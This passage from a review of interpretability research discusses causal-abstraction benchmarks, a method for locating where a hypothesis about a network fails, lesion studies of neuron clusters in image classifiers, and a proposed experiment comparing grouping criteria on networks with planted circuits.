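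The low scores for the carry, including about chance for every method on Gemma-2-2B, are hard to interpret. Because nobody planted the variable, they could mean that the methods failed or that there was nothing to find. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not compute a carry at all, or may represent it non-linearly. The first explanation is plausible, since Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to add by combining a rough estimate of the sum with its last digit.

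*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports later entries to the benchmark. One team added non-linear functions to the training of learned directions, which raised the best scores on Llama to 79% for country, 89% for continent and 79% for language. The score for the carry stayed at 65%. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model, the problem Sutter and colleagues demonstrated, and they call for more controls.

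### Finding where a hypothesis fails

An accuracy of 78% could mean that a hypothesis is slightly wrong everywhere, or that it is right on some inputs and wrong on others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, propose a way to find out:

1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a location in the network that at least partly matches a variable in the hypothesis.
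3. Run interchange interventions between pairs of inputs, and link two inputs if swaps in both directions give the predicted answers. Then look for a large set of inputs in which at least 98% of pairs are linked.
4. Train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to the set, and use it to work out what they have in common.

They tested this on a version of GPT-2 that they had trained to evaluate a formula with three true-or-false conditions:

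$$o_5 = (o_1 \text{ and } o_2) \text{ or } o_3.$$

The first hypothesis was deliberately incomplete and contained only the answer, $o_5$. One location in layer 7 matched it with an accuracy of about 78%.

The linked set consisted mainly of inputs on which $o_1$ and $o_2$ were not both true. On these inputs the answer equals $o_3$, so a location that stores only $o_3$ appears to store the answer. To see where the illusion breaks down, write $o_4$ for "$o_1$ and $o_2$", and suppose that we copy this location from a source input on which $o_3$ is false:

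| $o_4$ on base input | $o_4$ on source input | Predicted answer | Actual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | False | False |
| False | True | True | False |
| True | False | False | True |
| True | True | True | True |

The swap fails whenever the two inputs differ in $o_4$. If $o_3$ is true on the source input, both answers are true and the swap always succeeds.

This explanation is consistent with the measured accuracy of 78%. If the three conditions are independent and each is true half the time, $o_4$ is true on a quarter of inputs, so two random inputs differ in it with probability 3/8. The source's $o_3$ is false half the time, so 3/16 of swaps should fail, giving an accuracy of about 81%.

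Li and colleagues added $o_4$ to the hypothesis and repeated the procedure. A location in layer 5 partly matched $o_4$, and $o_1$ was false on every input in its linked set. This let them split $o_4$ into $o_1$ and $o_2$, which completed the hypothesis. They conclude that the network evaluates the formula as written rather than in the equivalent form "($o_1$ or $o_3$) and ($o_2$ or $o_3$)".

The network learned only from inputs and answers, so nobody built this algorithm into it. The researchers also described the linked sets in terms of $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$, which they knew from the formula. Someone studying a language model would have to guess which conditions to look for.

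The method also recovered a pattern that other researchers had found by hand. Gemma-2-2B read a list of ten facts, such as who filled a cup with beer, and answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model looks up the answer by the fact's position in the list. The method found that this hypothesis held for the first three facts and the last one, but not for the six in the middle.

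High accuracy within a linked set can be misleading, though. Li and colleagues tested a learned location for a city's language in Llama 3.1 8B. It scored only 14.3% overall, but about 98% within sets of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so even a location that stores no information about language would score well within these sets.

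For a supernode, a researcher could swap the "Texas" group between many pairs of prompts and look for sets of prompts within which the swaps succeed. If swaps worked among questions about capitals and among questions about senators, but not between the two kinds of question, the group would probably be missing a distinction.

### Lesioning clusters of neurons

Filan, Hod, Casper and colleagues tested clusters of neurons in image classifiers several years before researchers began grouping features into supernodes. In *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), they represented each network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and larger weights as stronger links. They divided the neurons into groups with spectral clustering and scored the result by how much of the link strength crossed between groups. They compared each network with 320 copies whose weights they had shuffled within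 each layer.

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) reports that trained networks are typically easier to cluster than untrained ones. All ten networks trained on pictures of clothing had a better clustering score than every one of their shuffled copies. So did seven of ten trained on handwritten digits, but only one of ten trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Training with dropout, which randomly switches neurons off, raised the count to ten for digits and nine for CIFAR-10.

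The researchers also lesioned the clusters by setting their neurons to zero. In the 2020 paper, a cluster counted as important if it met three conditions. It had to contain at least 5% of the layer's neurons, lesioning it had to reduce accuracy by more than one percentage point, and that reduction had to be larger than for any of 100 random sets of the same size from the same layer. Some clusters met all three, but lesioning many others reduced accuracy more than lesioning the random sets did, though not by enough to matter in practice.

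Hod, Filan and colleagues extended these tests to larger networks in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021). They clustered neurons by weights or by correlations between activations, either across the whole network or around one layer at a time. They compared each cluster's neurons in a given layer with 19 random groups of the same size from that layer. Each measure in the table covers 20 combinations of network and clustering method.

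| Measure | Combinations with more high-scoring clusters than expected by chance | Combinations where the average cluster scored above random groups |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of accuracy after a lesion | 20 | 7 |
| Difference in loss between image classes | 7 | 0 |
| How strongly one image can activate the whole cluster | 20 | 16 |

Some of the differences in the middle column are not statistically significant, but the clustering evidently found some important groups, along with many that mattered no more than random ones. Lesioning a cluster usually affected the classes more evenly than lesioning a random group did, so the clusters were not specialised by class. However, the neurons within a cluster tended to respond to the same visual features.

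Hod and colleagues ran a small side experiment in which they had a fairly clear idea of the right answer. They trained networks on images of two digits side by side, with the last digit of their sum as the label. Almost all of the clusters in the first layer responded mainly to one of the two digits, and they were more selective than random groups.

Clusters based on weights and those based on correlations did about equally well in the lesion tests, so the tests gave no reason to prefer either. Some clusters may have been important because they grouped duplicate neurons together, since removing every copy does more harm than removing a few. Hod and colleagues think this explains only part of their results, because clustering by weights should be less likely to group duplicates but did about as well as clustering by correlations.

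### A direct comparison of the criteria

None of these studies scores the same candidate groupings by a validity index, by stability and by intervention, and then compares the scores with a known answer. The tools for such an experiment mostly exist. It could go as follows:

1. Write 30 short programs with at least four intermediate variables each, and train a small transformer to follow each program using Gupta and colleagues' method. Assign each variable to between three and ten neurons instead of a whole head or MLP, and leave about a third of the neurons unassigned. Discard any network that fails the swap tests on new inputs.
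2. Include difficult cases. For example, train some unassigned neurons to copy a group member without affecting the answer, as in the echo pair, and divide some variables between neurons that are never active together, as in the split pair.
3. Prepare about 200 candidate groupings of each network's neurons. These should include the true grouping, versions of it with a few neurons moved or groups merged, random groupings with matching sizes and layers, and the output of standard clustering algorithms for several values of $k$.
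4. Compute each candidate's silhouette, once from activations and once from effects. To measure stability, cluster the neurons again on 50 random halves of the inputs and average the overlap between each candidate group and its closest match. For the causal score, match groups to variables using one set of swaps and measure accuracy on another, including swaps of the ungrouped neurons.
5. Remove the true grouping, let each criterion pick its favourite from the rest, and measure how close that favourite is to the truth. A suitable measure is the share of neuron pairs that both groupings put together or both keep apart, corrected for chance.

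Candidates from the same network are not independent, so each network should count as one observation. If one criterion came closer to the truth than another in at least 21 of the 30 networks, a two-sided sign test would give a p-value below 0.05.

Some coarser groupings may also be correct, so the researchers should measure the distance to the nearest correct one. They can identify it by testing merged versions of the program.

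The causal score also has an unfair advantage, because the networks were trained to pass interchange interventions. The true grouping will pass by construction, so the experiment would mainly test whether wrong groupings fail. Adding interventions not used in training, such as replacing a group's activations with their averages, would help. Setting activations to zero would be a worse choice, because in Gupta and colleagues' networks, replacing the activations of parts outside the circuit with their averages had no effect, but setting them to zero did.

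### Do planted structures resemble trained ones?

A criterion could do well in this experiment and still fail on a language model. Gupta and colleagues' networks are more realistic than compiled ones in some respects. In the example they show, the weights are distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained network. The effect on accuracy of removing the parts that ACDC rejects is also closer to the effect in an ordinarily trained network. But networks with similar weight distributions can organise their computations very differently.

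Each planted network also performs only one small task, while a language model uses the same features for many tasks, so its feature groups are more likely to overlap. Their boundaries are probably less sharp too, because ordinary training has no penalty on unassigned parts like the one Gupta and colleagues used.

Lindner and colleagues regard success on compiled models as a minimum requirement. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on their small networks will not give faithful results on large language models. Their own results give some reason to doubt this. Two gradient-based methods did poorly, and the gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because the networks had been trained to perfect scores. *ADAG* also computes its profiles from gradients, so it might fail on planted networks for a reason that doesn't apply to Llama. One of the two methods did about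 as well as ACDC when it was changed to average gradients over several points, so researchers could try the same change before rejecting a grouping method that fails.
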